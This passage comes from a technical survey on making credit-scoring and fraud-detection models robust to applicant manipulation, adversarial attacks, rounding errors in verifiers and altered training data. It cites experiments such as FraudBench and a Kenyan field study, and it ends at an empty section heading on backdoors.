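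It can be hard to tell which case applies. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which wanting larger digital loans was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in a mobile-money account. The savings balance alone doesn't show whether the saver has become a safer borrower, and the same is true of a card balance that an applicant clears just before applying.

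The lender needs to know whether raising the balance causes better repayment, and a correlation in past records can't establish that. John Miller and colleagues proved in 2020 that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving this kind of causal problem.

### Prediction sets that allow for manipulation

Conformal prediction gives each applicant a set of likely outcomes, but it fails when applicants alter their records after calibration. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) adapts the method by calibrating on the worst alteration in a stated list.

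Take a past borrower who defaulted. If the model gave her a 40% chance of default, her ordinary score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If a listed alteration could have lowered that chance to 15%, her score becomes 0.85. The lender calculates this worst score for every calibration case and sets the threshold from the results in the usual way. If the original records are exchangeable, so are the worst scores, and the usual ranking argument gives

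P[ the set contains the true outcome under every listed alteration ] ≥ 1 − α

The list of alterations should include making no change, so that the guarantee also covers honest applicants. Csillag and colleagues assume that alterations never change the outcome, so their theory does not cover a customer who really improves her finances.

They tested the method on the Taiwanese card data, with simulated customers who tried to look unlikely to default. In one simulation, customers weighed the benefit of each change against its cost. In the other, customers repeatedly tried random changes and kept the best. The target was 90%.

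| Model | Simulated response | Ordinary coverage | Strategic coverage | Extra outcomes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard XGBoost | Benefit against cost | 77% | 90% | 0.46 |
| Standard XGBoost | Random search | 74% | 91% | 0.41 |
| XGBoost retrained on altered data | Benefit against cost | 75% | 90% | 0.39 |
| XGBoost retrained on altered data | Random search | 78% | 91% | 0.32 |

These are overall rates, which can hide missed defaults. About 78% of customers in this data repaid, so predicting {repay} for everyone would match the best ordinary result. Even with 90% coverage, the prediction sets could omit default for almost half of the customers who defaulted. Csillag and colleagues also provide a version with a separate threshold for each outcome.

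The guarantee requires larger sets. On the Adult census data, which has only two possible outcomes, the average set grew by 1.65 outcomes with one simulated response. At least 65% of the strategic sets must therefore have contained both outcomes, and such sets give a lender no information.

### Retraining on a population that the model has changed

Lenders usually retrain their models, so applicants respond to a new rule and the lender then responds to them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction in 2020 to study this loop. Write D(f) for the population that results when the lender uses model f. A model f* is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the population it creates:

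f* minimises E[loss(f)] over the population D(f*)

Retraining a stable model on its own population therefore gives the same model again.

A lender that charges higher interest when it predicts more defaults makes its loans harder to repay. If the predicted default rate is θ and the actual rate is 3% + 0.5θ, a prediction of 3% produces 4.5% defaults. Retraining raises the prediction to 4.5%, which produces 5.25% defaults, and with further retraining both rates approach 6%. The model that predicts 6% is stable, but it is not necessarily the best one for the lender or its customers. If the lender had kept charging as if the risk were 3%, only 4.5% of borrowers would have defaulted.

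The 0.5 in this example is the feedback strength L. In general, L is a number that satisfies

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × d(f, g)

for any two models f and g, where TV is total variation and d measures how different the models are. In the example, retraining settles because each round halves the remaining gap. For more general models, the usual proof requires Lβ/γ to be below 1, where β and γ are the largest and smallest rates at which the slope of the expected loss can change. This proof doesn't cover boosted trees, whose loss has no such smooth shape.

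Without such conditions, retraining can keep failing. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a linear rule based on three behaviours, with parameters chosen to show a large effect. Its squared error was 0.25 on the training data but 4,198 once people responded. Retraining switched between two kinds of rule, and after 1,000 rounds the error in use still swung between 8,401 and 1,101. Every version looked accurate on its own training data. A rule that accounted for these responses had an error of 7.27 on the training data and 6.86 in use.

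### Coverage at a stable point

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, asked when prediction sets can keep their coverage on the population of a stable model. They proved that if the feedback strength L is 1 or more, no finite-sample procedure can guarantee both the target coverage and informative sets in every environment with that L.

The proof compares two worlds. In one, the default rate is always slightly higher than predicted, so retraining pushes it up until almost everyone defaults. In the other, it is always slightly lower, so retraining pushes it down until almost everyone repays. The difference at any one prediction can be too small to detect in the lender's sample. But at the stable point, the right set is {default} in one world and {repay} in the other, so the only safe answer is a set that contains both outcomes. More data doesn't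 solve this, because for any sample size there are two worlds too similar to tell apart. A particular market with L above 1 may still be manageable, since the theorem rules out only a guarantee that works for all such markets.

When L is below 1, informative guarantees are possible but need more data. If the default rate is a + Lθ, the stable prediction is

θ* = a / (1 − L)

An error of one percentage point in estimating a becomes an error of two points in θ* at L = 0.5, and of ten points at L = 0.9. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the lender needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as many records to compensate. That is 4 times as many at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. These factors describe how the requirement grows, and exact sample sizes can differ. In a simulation with L up to 0.7, the number of records needed to get within two points of the target coverage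 was close to

107 / (1 − L)² + 97

which gives 204 records without feedback and 525 at L = 0.5, or about 2.6 times as many.

To obtain the guarantee, the lender repeatedly deploys the model, collects outcomes and retrains. It then calibrates the final model on fresh data. If that model is within distance ε of the stable one, its coverage on the stable population is at least 1 − α − Lε. For a 90% target (α = 0.1) with L = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, coverage is at least 89%.

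A lender would need a long time to reach a stable point by retraining, because defaults take months to appear. The method with the fewest assumptions uses log n / log(1/L) rounds, rounded up, for a total of n records. With 10,000 records, that is 14 rounds at L = 0.5 and 88 at L = 0.9. If each round takes a year, the economy will have changed long before the model stabilizes.

Whether L is below 1 also depends on how the lender measures the distance between models. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of a bank that approves applicants above a cut-off on a score from 0 to 1. If receiving a loan changes the chance of default by λ, and the density of applicants at any score is at most B, then L = λB. With λ = 0.1 and B = 5, L is 0.5. If the bank rescales the same scores to run from 0 to 100, B falls to 0.05 and L to 0.005, although nothing about the applicants has changed. The limit of 1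 has a clear meaning when the model's output is a default rate, as in the interest-rate example, but a lender can't simply apply it to any cut-off.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran an experiment with real borrower records from the Give Me Some Credit data and simulated manipulation. As the manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well below its 90% target. Their method kept coverage close to 90% by giving wider intervals.

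The comparison favours their method because the ordinary one was calibrated on records from before the manipulation. A lender would also regain 90% coverage if it left its model unchanged and recalibrated on new outcomes from the population that had responded to that model. Repeated retraining matters only if the lender plans to keep updating the model itself.

### A field experiment in Kenya

The results so far either assume the cost of manipulation is known or simulate it. Björkegren and colleagues measured it in a preregistered experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery charging, to imitate the digital lenders that score Kenyans on such data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what a model predicted about them, such as their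 income or intelligence.

The participants took part in weekly challenges. In control weeks, their pay didn't depend on how they used their phones, which revealed their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. The size of the response showed how costly that behaviour was to change. If changing a behaviour by Δ costs ½cΔ² and each unit earns a reward β, a person gains most by choosing

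Δ = β / c

so a large response to a small reward means that c is low.

In the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the estimate of c is 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. The same reward per action would therefore produce about 14 times as many extra texts as extra outgoing calls. People also differed widely in how easily they could change their behaviour.

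Björkegren and colleagues used these costs to train a linear rule. Ordinary training fits a rule to the behaviour in the data, x, while their method fits it to the behaviour that the rule would produce, x + C⁻¹β, where C contains the costs and β contains the rule's weights. The resulting rule usually gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. They compared their method with LASSO, a standard linear method that drops the less useful columns. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for instance, that they had a high income. Some saw the exact formula and a calculator for their expected pay, while others were told only what the app was designed to predict.

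The new rules predicted more accurately on average than LASSO. Revealing the formula reduced performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 points) for the standard rules and by 9.3% (4.2 points) for the new ones. The new method therefore reduced this loss by 59% (18.7 points), though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

This is good evidence that anticipating manipulation can help with real people, but it doesn't certify any decision. The rules predicted personal characteristics instead of defaults, and each challenge lasted only a week, while borrowers who want larger loans have months to learn what works.

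### When the lender misjudges the costs

In the score example, the cut-off of 620 is right only if applicants can buy up to 20 points. If they can buy 30, people with true scores as low as 590 get loans. If they can buy only 10, the lender refuses qualified applicants with true scores between 600 and 610. With 0.5% of applicants at each point, either mistake makes 5% of decisions wrong.

The Kenyan team tested a cheaper source of cost estimates by asking people hypothetical questions. The answers implied that making a call was only 1.4 times as costly as sending a text, compared with 14 times in the experiment. Even so, the survey estimates helped with income. Based on the behaviour measured in the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues predicted these average errors in dollars:

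| Rule for income | Formula secret | Formula public |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 3.572 | 3.876 |
| Costs from survey | 3.577 | 3.644 |
| Costs from experiment | 3.584 | 3.591 |

When the formula was public, the survey-based rule achieved about 80% as much improvement as the rule based on experimental costs. It brought no improvement for intelligence. These figures are predictions from the same cost model that produced the experimental rule, so they probably favour that rule.

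Strategic conformal prediction has a formal guarantee for when the lender misjudges how people will respond, but the guarantee can be vacuous. Coverage falls by at most the average total variation between the real response and the closest one on the list. If the lender expects everyone to overstate their income by exactly £2,000 and they overstate it by £2,001, the total variation is 1, as with the £1 payroll change, so the bound guarantees nothing. Csillag and colleagues therefore advise adding randomness to the listed responses so that they overlap with the real ones. In their experiments, coverage held when people made less effort than expected, but generally not when they made more.

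### Coordinated applicants and secret rules

In the basic game, each applicant pays her own costs and responds alone. Suppose it costs £10,000 to discover which details a lender checks. No individual would pay that for an approval worth £200, but a broker with 100 clients could charge each of them £100 to cover it. The lender would then underestimate manipulation even if it had measured every individual's costs correctly. Cheaper manipulation also strengthens the feedback, so L could rise above 1 without any change to the model.

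A fraud ring can also invent applicants. Strategic conformal prediction allows for altered records but assumes that the people behind them come from the same population as before, so its guarantee doesn't cover a sudden wave of invented applicants.

Keeping the rule secret doesn't reliably prevent people from gaming it. Björkegren and colleagues describe a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months. He worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

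Secrecy can also hurt qualified applicants. Suppose the cut-off is 620, but applicants think it is equally likely to be 620 or 680. A qualified applicant with a score of 605 would have to pay £150 for a half chance of an approval worth £200. That isn't worthwhile, so she doesn't buy the points and the lender refuses her. A cut-off that was right for applicants who knew the rule is therefore too high when they have to guess.

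The lender could reveal part of the rule, for example by publishing a list of possible cut-offs that includes the real one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that choosing the best list is NP-hard when applicants can hold any beliefs about the rule, even if every possible rule is a cut-off on a single score. The lender would also need to know those beliefs, which are probably harder to measure than the cost of sending a text.

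## Experiments with feasible attacks on financial data

A certificate is useful to a lender or card issuer only if it covers the changes that applicants and fraudsters can make. Most published certificates instead cover a ball, the set of all records within a fixed distance of the original. Researchers who attack financial models have had to describe feasible changes more carefully, because a payment system may reject an impossible record before it reaches the model.

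Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the rules for a feasible change into four kinds. First, the attacker can't change some columns, such as those the lender fills in. Second, the other columns have lower and upper limits. Third, each column has a type, so the number of accounts, for example, must be a whole number. Fourth, some rules link columns, such as the formula for a loan's instalment. These rules separate possible records from impossible ones, but they don't account for what a change costs the attacker or what it earns.

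### Attackers with a budget

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that distance is the wrong limit on attacks against tabular data. A small ball around a $200 payment contains a $201 payment but not a $2,000 one, although a thief would much prefer to get the larger payment approved. They replace distance with a cost c(x, x′), the amount an attacker must spend to turn record x into x′. The total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each column, as it is for the rule-based attackers used with decision trees.

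A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for every record. A utility-bounded attacker spends more when there is more to gain. Write g(x) for what a successful attack on x earns and τ for the smallest profit the attacker will accept. The attacker then makes any change that works and satisfies

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

Suppose a thief wants to keep at least $50 from each fraud. The thief can then spend up to $150 on changes to a $200 fraud and up to $1,950 on changes to a $2,000 one. If the card issuer certifies every fraud alert against changes costing up to $500, the certificate covers $350 more than necessary for the smaller fraud and $1,450 too little for the larger one.

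Kireev and colleagues tested these attackers on three data sets. They also trained models with every changeable field set to zero. Nobody can fool such a model by altering those fields, so its robustness to these changes is guaranteed without a verifier. A certified model that uses the fields is worth having only if it is more accurate than the model that ignores them.

| Data | Accuracy with all fields | Without changeable fields | Random guessing |
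|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 Twitter accounts (bots) | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| 600,000 IEEE-CIS payments (fraud) | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| 300,000 Home Credit applicants (default) | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Ignoring the changeable fields barely worsens predictions for the Twitter accounts, but it leaves the home-loan model only a little better than guessing. In the home-loan data, 28 of the 33 fields were changeable.

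In the IEEE-CIS payment data, the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device. Kireev and colleagues put the cost of a different card at $20 and of the other two changes at $0.30 together. With a budget of $10, too little to change the card, the attack succeeded in 45.3% of cases, averaged over logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. With no spending limit, it succeeded in 68.2%, so about two-thirds of the successes needed no more than $0.30.

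The average profit from a successful attack on these payments ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. For home loans it was between $400,000 and $600,000, but that figure counts the whole loan as the attacker's gain, which is accurate only if the borrower never intends to repay.

The main defence was adversarial training, which adds altered records to the training data. It worked when the assumed attacker matched the real one. On the home loans, training against a fixed budget did little to stop profit-seeking attackers. With an assumed budget of $4,000, the attacker's average profit could rise. Training with budgets tied to the size of each loan improved robustness against both kinds of attacker. Even when it protected only loans worth more than $1 million to the attacker, it reduced the attacker's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy.

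These results are based on hypothetical costs, but a defender needs only a lower limit on each cost, because a model that resists an attacker at those limits also resists one whose changes cost more.

### FraudBench and the timing of the rules

FraudBench, which Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026, tests how much it matters when an experiment applies the rules for valid records. It uses four data sets: anonymised card payments, IEEE-CIS payments, Lending Club loans and Sparkov's simulated card payments. The models are a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages these two with logistic regression. Each experiment runs with three random seeds. The main attack can change each processed column by up to 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical columns.

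The benchmark compares three protocols. The first ignores the rules for valid records, the second runs the same attack and then discards invalid records, and the third repairs the record after each step of the attack. For example, a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If the attack raises the loan to $10,500 without changing the instalment, the record is impossible, so the repair changes the instalment to $348.75. A stricter version of the third protocol also freezes fields that the attacker can't control, such as credit-bureau records.

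The table gives the average number of valid records that changed the undefended neural network's decision.

| Data | Discard invalid records afterwards | Repair during the attack | Repair and freeze fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the Lending Club data, the attack rarely produced valid records by accident. A lender that only discarded invalid records would mistake the resulting low count for evidence that its model was almost immune.

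Freezing fields raised the count from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though it weakens the attacker, because it stopped the attack from breaking other rules. The attack changed about 2,830 decisions in both versions, but only 73.2% of them were counted before the fields were frozen.

Freezing the fields a fraudster cannot control had the opposite effect on the IEEE-CIS payments, because the network relied mostly on those fields. Zeng and colleagues measure detection by PR-AUC, which is higher when a model ranks rare frauds above legitimate payments. The network scored 0.433 with no attack, 0.079 when the attack could change any field, and 0.412 when it could change only the fields a fraudster controls.

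However, this result covers only small changes in numbers. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can lower the "yes" for a record's category from 1 to 0.9 and raise another category's "no" from 0 to 0.1. The repair then turns the largest value back into the "yes", which always restores the original category, so the attack can never switch a payment from one device or card type to another. Kireev and colleagues tested exactly these switches on the same data and found that they worked in about half of cases. The models and samples differ, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable, but a certificate for small numerical changes would not cover the cheap categorical ones.

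### Rankings and defences

The main attack follows the slope of the model's score, so it doesn't work on boosted trees. Zeng and colleagues compared model families using Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost last when the attack ignored the rules. Discarding invalid records reversed that order. On Lending Club, discarding them moved the ensemble ahead of XGBoost into first place.

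Neither ranking shows which model a bank should choose. The first includes impossible records, and the second mostly reflects performance without an attack, because so few altered records remain. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network's filtered score was 0.432 under Square Attack and 0.433 without an attack. FraudBench has no results for this attack under the third protocol, so it remains unclear whether boosted trees resist feasible changes better than neural networks do.

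Among the defences for the neural network, adversarial training did best on the three data sets with rules. With repair and frozen fields, it raised PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. Clipping extreme values before they reached the model made no difference on Lending Club and lowered the scores on the other two. Clipping is unlikely to catch an attack that moves each number by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

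FraudBench uses a random 10% of each data set and tests on a fifth of that. For the anonymised card payments, this leaves about ten frauds in the test set, which helps explain why the network's score varied so much between seeds (0.683 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.189). The split is also not chronological, so the model trains and tests on frauds from the same period. A deployed detector has to recognise frauds that come later, possibly from people who have learned how it works.

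### Weak attacks and false confidence

An experiment that allows only feasible attacks can still miss most of the successful ones if its search is poor. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares more than 200 neural networks on five data sets, only one of which, Lending Club, is financial. For Lending Club, it treats 19 columns as outside the applicant's control and enforces about ten rules linking columns. Its attack combines a fast gradient-based search with a slower one that doesn't need gradients.

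The table shows the share of bad loans that five network designs still flagged. The older attack, CPGD, also stayed within the rules. Its figures come from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, which tested it for comparison with newer attacks.

| Network | No attack | Older attack | Combined attack | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
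| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All five networks looked perfectly robust against the older attack, but under the combined attack three of them flagged fewer than 3% of bad loans. The networks had almost the same accuracy before the attacks, so accuracy did not predict these differences. Across the Lending Club models with ordinary training, the correlation between accuracy and robustness was only 0.15.

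Adversarial training greatly improved two designs but badly damaged two others. TabNet flagged no bad loans after adversarial training, even without an attack. Simonetto and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored feasibility rules had no relation to robustness to attacks that followed them.

The combined attack was still a standard test a year later, when *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applied it to networks pretrained on many tables.

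### A test on peer-to-peer loans

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, published in September 2026, tests three models on 396,030 Lending Club loans: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer. The attacks can change only six fields: income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, card utilisation, loan purpose and postcode. The one-step attack shifts every permitted number by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the predicted risk of default. The boundary attack looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and random corruption sets some values to their extremes. The table gives the transformer's AUC.

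| Training | No attack | One-step attack | Boundary attack | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| On the one-step attack | 90.1% | 98.0% | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| On a mixture of attacks | 90.3% | 97.9% | 91.7% | 87.5% |

Limiting the attacks to changeable fields made them much less harmful. In a preliminary test where every field could change, the one-step attack reduced AUC to 78%. But AUC understates the damage to a lender that uses a fixed threshold. The ordinary transformer caught 75.9% of defaults with no attack and 50.5% under the boundary attack.

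The adversarially trained model scored 98.0% under attack, higher than without it, because it learned to recognise the attack. The attack changed only the records of people who would default, and it moved them all by the same amount, so the model could identify defaulters by the shift. A fraudster who made changes of a different size would not leave the same trace. Against random corruption, the model trained on the one-step attack did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

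The model's accuracy on unaltered loans also rose, from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of defaults it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. A lender that looked only at accuracy would not see that the more robust model missed more defaults. Training on a mixture of attacks kept the share of defaults caught at 75.0% and gave the most balanced results. The same pattern appeared in loans from Prosper, another lending platform.

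An AUC of 90% is surprisingly high, given how poorly FraudBench's network ranked Lending Club loans. One possible reason is that the data contained information about the outcome. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data have this flaw. If so, the results may be weak evidence about models that must predict default without that information.

### From a radius to a feasible set

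These experiments show that a certificate's radius means little unless the reader knows how the data were scaled. The study of peer-to-peer data scaled each column from its lowest to its highest value. The highest income in the raw data is $8.7 million, and a tenth of that range is $870,000. The study removed some outliers during preparation, but even if it had capped incomes at $1 million, a budget of 0.1 would have allowed an applicant to add about $100,000 to her income. If the study had instead scaled incomes by their standard deviation, which is about $62,000, the same budget would have allowed a change of about $6,200.

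A radius also doesn't show which fields matter. On IEEE-CIS, a ball contains many records that would flip the decision but couldn't be produced by a fraudster, because they require changes to the card issuer's own data. A sound verifier would not certify those decisions, and the issuer might wrongly conclude that the model was unsafe. The same ball can exclude a change of device that costs ten cents, because switching a category changes the model's inputs by a large amount. Smoothing certificates also miss such changes when their radius is too small to cover a change of category.

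A more useful perturbation set combines the valid records, the fields an attacker can change and what the changes cost:

A(x) = { x′ : x′ is valid, its frozen fields equal those of x, and c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ }

Some exact verifiers for boosted trees could already handle much of this, because they accept linear rules and additive costs are just as easy to express. The instalment formula isn't linear in the interest rate, but for a fixed rate and term the instalment is proportional to the loan amount, so a verifier could check each combination of rate and term separately.

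Choosing a better set of allowed changes does not make a weak model robust. Attack results put an upper limit on what any verifier could certify, because every valid record that flips a decision is a counterexample. On FraudBench's test set of about 26,800 Lending Club loans, the attack flipped more than a tenth of the decisions by altering only changeable fields and keeping the records valid. At most about 89% of the decisions could therefore be certified against such changes, and the lender would need a different model to certify more.

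### What attack experiments cannot show

An attack that finds nothing doesn't establish a lower limit on robustness, as the older attack on the Lending Club networks demonstrates. An attack's result also depends on what the attacker knows. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes ten scenarios, ranging from an attacker with full access to the model and its training data to one with no access to either and no knowledge of the rules. A model that survives the weakest attacker could still fail once an employee leaks its details, whereas a certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows.

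These experiments used computer searches rather than observing real fraudsters. They measure how often a search can change a model's decision, which may be very different from how often people try to. A bank may ask for payslips or call the customer, and a thief who needs thousands of attempts to find a working change may be caught first. The experiments also leave out other attacks, such as taking over a genuine customer's account.

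The experiments also treat some changes as attacks even though a lender should welcome them. FraudBench allows borrowers to alter the loan amount and term as well as facts about themselves, and it counts any changed decision, in either direction, as a success. But an applicant who asks for a smaller loan will actually get one, and it may be easier to repay, so the model may be right to approve her.

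## Differences between the certified model and the model in use

Attack experiments test a model by running it, while proofs analyse a description of the model, which can differ from the software that decides on applications. A proof also takes the trained model as given, regardless of who supplied it or what records it was trained on. If a bank keeps its model secret, outsiders may be unable to check the proof.

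### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a neural network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers store each number with limited precision and round the result of most operations. Suppose a score is the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, and the lender approves applicants with positive scores. The exact total is 1, so the applicant should be approved. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, can't represent 16,777,217, so the first addition rounds back to 16,777,216. The total is then 0, and the lender refuses the applicant. If the computer adds the two large numbers first, the total is 1.

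Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretically sound verifiers, whose bounds hold for the network's exact output, from practically sound ones, whose bounds hold for the output of the deployed software. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. The deployed output depends on the number format and on the order of the additions, which can change from run to run on parallel hardware. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

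Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently once deployed, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to them. They suggest a possible solution, fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a multiple of one small unit and keeps rounding errors within known limits.

The danger seems small for honestly trained networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a formally verified certifier on three image networks and found none among the test images at the usual sizes of permitted change. Some specially chosen inputs did receive false certificates, but only for changes of about two millionths or less.

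The results were worse when someone with control of the weights had prepared the network. One such network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. On another, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. A lender therefore has more reason to worry about rounding in a model it bought than in one it trained itself.

### Guarantees that allow for rounding

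Murray also adapts Lipschitz certificates to rounded arithmetic. A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's constant, L, and adds an allowance for rounding. If m(x) is the computed margin by which the winning decision leads, the certificate covers every change up to a distance ε when

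m(x) > Lε + E₁ + E₂

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the applicant's own record x, and E₂ bounds it at every record within distance ε of x. Subtracting E₁ from the computed margin at x gives a lower bound on the exact margin there. Subtracting Lε as well gives a lower bound on the exact margin at any altered record within that distance, and then subtracting E₂ gives a lower bound on the margin the computer would calculate for that record.

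Suppose the margin is 0.50 and Lε is 0.40, so the exact certificate holds with 0.10 to spare. The decision is still certified if the two allowances add up to 0.07, but not if they add up to 0.11.

The table shows certified accuracy for three of Murray's networks in single precision. The last column uses tighter allowances, which the developer obtains by also running the network in double precision before deployment.

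| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Physics table (HIGGS) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

HIGGS is the dataset closest to credit data, with 28 numerical columns and 500,000 test cases. Accounting for rounding lowers its certified result by 3.6 percentage points, or by 0.7 with measurements. The loss is high for the photographs mainly because their inputs are very large compared with the permitted change. A standardised table with a few dozen columns should be less affected, unless the lender wants to certify only tiny changes.

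Murray's bound holds for any order of addition, so it covers parallel hardware that changes the order, provided the hardware follows standard rounding rules. The bound applies to networks built from ordinary dense layers. In half precision, it certified nothing. A proof assistant checked the theory but not the program that issues the certificates.

Boosted trees need a much simpler allowance, because they only compare numbers and add up leaf values. By the standard error bound, adding n numbers in single precision gives an error of at most about

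(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of their sizes)

When a model adds the leaf values of 300 trees in 32-bit arithmetic, and no leaf value is larger than 0.1 in magnitude, rounding can change the score by at most about 0.0005. A lender could allow for this by certifying a decision only if the score stays at least 0.001 from the decision threshold. The verifier must also store records and tree thresholds in the same number format as the deployed software, or the two could send the same record down different branches.

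### Preprocessing, blank fields and updates

Most proofs start from the columns that enter the model and ignore the steps that produce them. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) show how much those steps can matter. They trained an approval model on US mortgage applications from 2022 and found a record whose loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code, was about 2,932 standard deviations from the average. After they limited every column to the range between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the training data, the gap in approval rates between white and non-white applicants fell from 9.1 to 6.5 percentage points.

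Uddin and colleagues attribute the difference to that one record, which is hard to believe. It was one of 102,477 records held back from training, and the smaller group had about 19,000 people, so changing one person's decision could move the gap by only about 0.005 percentage points. Limits on other extreme values, perhaps including some in the training data, must have caused most of the fall. Whichever explanation is right, a fairness certificate for the model means little unless it also specifies the cleaning rules.

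Blank fields cause a similar problem. Suppose a lender's software replaces a missing income with the median, £30,000. An applicant who earns £18,000 and leaves the field blank gets the score of someone who earns £30,000. A certificate for income errors of up to 10% covers only £16,200 to £19,800 for this applicant, so it doesn't cover the substituted figure. XGBoost instead sends missing values down a preset branch at each split in a tree, and a verifier that allows only numbers in the column may never examine the combination of branches that a blank follows. Adding "blank" to the permitted values fixes this.

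Updates can invalidate a certificate without anyone at the lender noticing. A vendor may retrain its model, or a credit bureau may change how it counts open accounts. A lender that holds the model file can store with the certificate a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, the data-preparation code and the threshold. It can then set the decision system to run only if the fingerprint still matches. This doesn't work for a vendor model that the lender can only query, and it doesn't detect a change in a bureau's definitions. Supervisors' guidance on vendor models, covered in a later section, addresses part of this problem.

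When few fields can change, a lender can avoid most of these gaps by running the deployed system on every permitted version of a record. If each run takes a tenth of a millisecond, a million versions take less than two minutes. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, the result is an exact certificate that accounts for rounding, data cleaning and blank fields.

### Altered training records

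A certificate for a finished model can't show whether someone tampered with the data that produced it. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a certificate for this problem, based on dividing the training data and taking a vote:

1. Divide the training records into 50 groups by a fixed rule, so that each record's group doesn't depend on the other records.
2. Train one sub-model on each group, using nothing from the other groups.
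3. Let the 50 sub-models vote on each applicant.

Suppose 35 sub-models vote to refuse an applicant and 15 vote to approve her. Adding or removing one training record affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. After nine such changes, the vote is at worst 26 to 24 and the refusal stands. After ten, it could be 25 to 25. For vote counts a and b, the number of changes that the decision is certain to survive is

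(a − b − 1) / 2, rounded down

Altering an existing record can do more damage than adding one. If a record's contents determine its group, altering it can move it to another group, which affects two votes. The refusal then withstands only four altered records, compared with nine if the group depends on an application number that nobody can change.

Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd extended the idea to numerical predictions in 2022 by using the median of the sub-models' outputs. If 35 of 50 sub-models predict a loss below £3,000, the median stays below £3,000 after any nine changes to the training data. In their experiments, which included house-sales data, they could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of predictions when 1% of the training data was corrupt, and up to 30% when 4% was. These are their best results, so a lender should expect to guarantee fewer predictions.

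Stronger protection requires more sub-models, which leaves less data for each. Even when all 50 sub-models agree, their prediction is guaranteed to hold against only 24 added records, and a guarantee against 1,000 would take at least 2,001 sub-models. The European card-fraud data contains fewer than 500 frauds, so each of 50 sub-models would have only about ten to learn from. The method suits lenders that have a lot of data and a reason to fear a small number of bad records.

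The guarantee also fails if the sub-models share any step that depends on the training data. If a lender calculates percentile limits for a column from all its records, as in the mortgage example, one altered record can affect all 50 sub-models. To keep the guarantee, the lender needs to calculate separate limits from each group's records or set the limits without using the training data.

### Backdoors that no test can find

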